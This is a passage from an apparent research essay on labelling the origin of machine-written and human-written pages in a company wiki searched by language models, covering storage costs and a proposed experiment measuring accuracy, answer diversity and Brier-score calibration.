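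The preference is less consistent for health information. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) cites one study in which people trusted machine-written medical answers too much and others in which they preferred human advice. None of these results measures how readers treat an unlabeled page, but readers who assume a person wrote it may give it the same undeserved credit.

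Models seem to treat text without a named source differently from text with one. All 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' study favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Popov found that the same texts often scored lower under a neutral filename than under the name of a person or an AI model. A wiki could therefore mark unlabelled pages "origin unknown" instead of leaving the field blank, which would also warn readers not to assume that a person wrote them.

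This remedy might lead a model to prefer a fully labelled machine summary to an old test report marked "origin unknown". The firm should therefore label its existing root sources first, even though people wrote them.

A person can also write up a model's answer in her own words. Druck and Smith describe a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article based on it herself. A "machine-written" label would be inaccurate and no detector would flag the article, but it could still narrow the range of later answers. In a wiki that records inputs, fetching and grouping would still work, because the system could use the article's label to trace it to the model's answer. Excluding or demoting text based on who wrote it would miss the article. On the open web, where hardly anyone records what a writer consulted, none of the five uses would catch it.

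The remaining objection is that tracing sources takes storage and time. A rough calculation suggests that the labels need little space. Suppose the wiki has 100,000 pages of 40 chunks each. A 500-byte label for each page takes 50 MB, and a 36-byte pointer in each chunk takes another 144 MB. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers of four bytes, the embeddings take 16 GB, so the labels and pointers add about 1%. Keeping old versions takes more space. Ten versions of every page, at 50 KB each, would take 50 GB before compression.

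Tracing need not slow the search much either. When someone saves a page, the software can merge the root sources of all its inputs into one list, so a later search needs only one extra lookup per result. Reading the sources takes more computation each time, because a 10,000-word test report takes up far more of the prompt than a one-line summary. Retrieving only the relevant passages would reduce this, but could miss a condition stated elsewhere in the report.

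### An experiment to compare the five uses

The studies above used different documents, models and measures, so we cannot rank the five uses from their results. A fair comparison would test all five on the same store. Researchers could write 500 test reports for an invented firm, so that no model could know the facts from training. Some claims would rest on one report and others on two or three independent ones. About a tenth of the reports should contain a false result, because otherwise fetching the root source could never mislead the model.

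Models from at least two companies would first summarise the reports. The researchers would then introduce known errors into some of the summaries, for example by removing conditions, broadening claims or changing values. Over ten rounds, the models would answer questions from search results, and their answers would go into the store with full labels. Each round should also add new human-written reports, as would happen in a real company. Each way of using the label needs its own copy of the store, because the documents retrieved in one round affect what the models write in the next.

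Two controls would make the results easier to interpret, one system that ignores the labels and another that shuffles them among the documents before showing them to the model. The shuffled labels matter because any extra text can change a model's behaviour. In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's tests, adding irrelevant material reduced the effect of document order on Qwen3.5-27B from 42 to 16 points. A further system should combine fetching with grouping, since a company could use both.

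The researchers would have to measure three outcomes:

- Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct and include the necessary conditions. The researchers should also count how many of the inserted errors reappear in each round.
- Diversity is the number of different root sources and named items that appear when a model answers the same open question ten times.
- Calibration is how well a model's stated probabilities match the facts. A standard measure is the Brier score, (1/N) · Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the stated probability of claim i and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

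The Brier score would expose double counting. If the evidence justifies a probability of 31%, as in the earlier design-fault example, a model that gives 31% for many such claims will score about 0.21 on average. A model that counts three summaries as extra evidence and gives 97% will score about 0.65.

If about 70% of answers are correct, reliably detecting a five-point difference between two systems takes roughly 1,300 questions per system, or fewer if both answer the same ones. The researchers should also run the whole process several times, because Druck and Smith got different answers when they repeated the same question. They should then repeat the process with 30% and 60% of the labels missing, since exclusion would let unlabelled machine text through and fetching would lose some of the links it follows.

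If excluding labeled summaries worked as well as fetching their sources, even on questions where the search had missed the original report, a company could use the simpler method and filter the summaries out. If models that saw the labels were as well calibrated as models that received grouped documents, the company would not need software to group documents. A method that worked only when every summary was labeled could still suit a company wiki, but not the open web.
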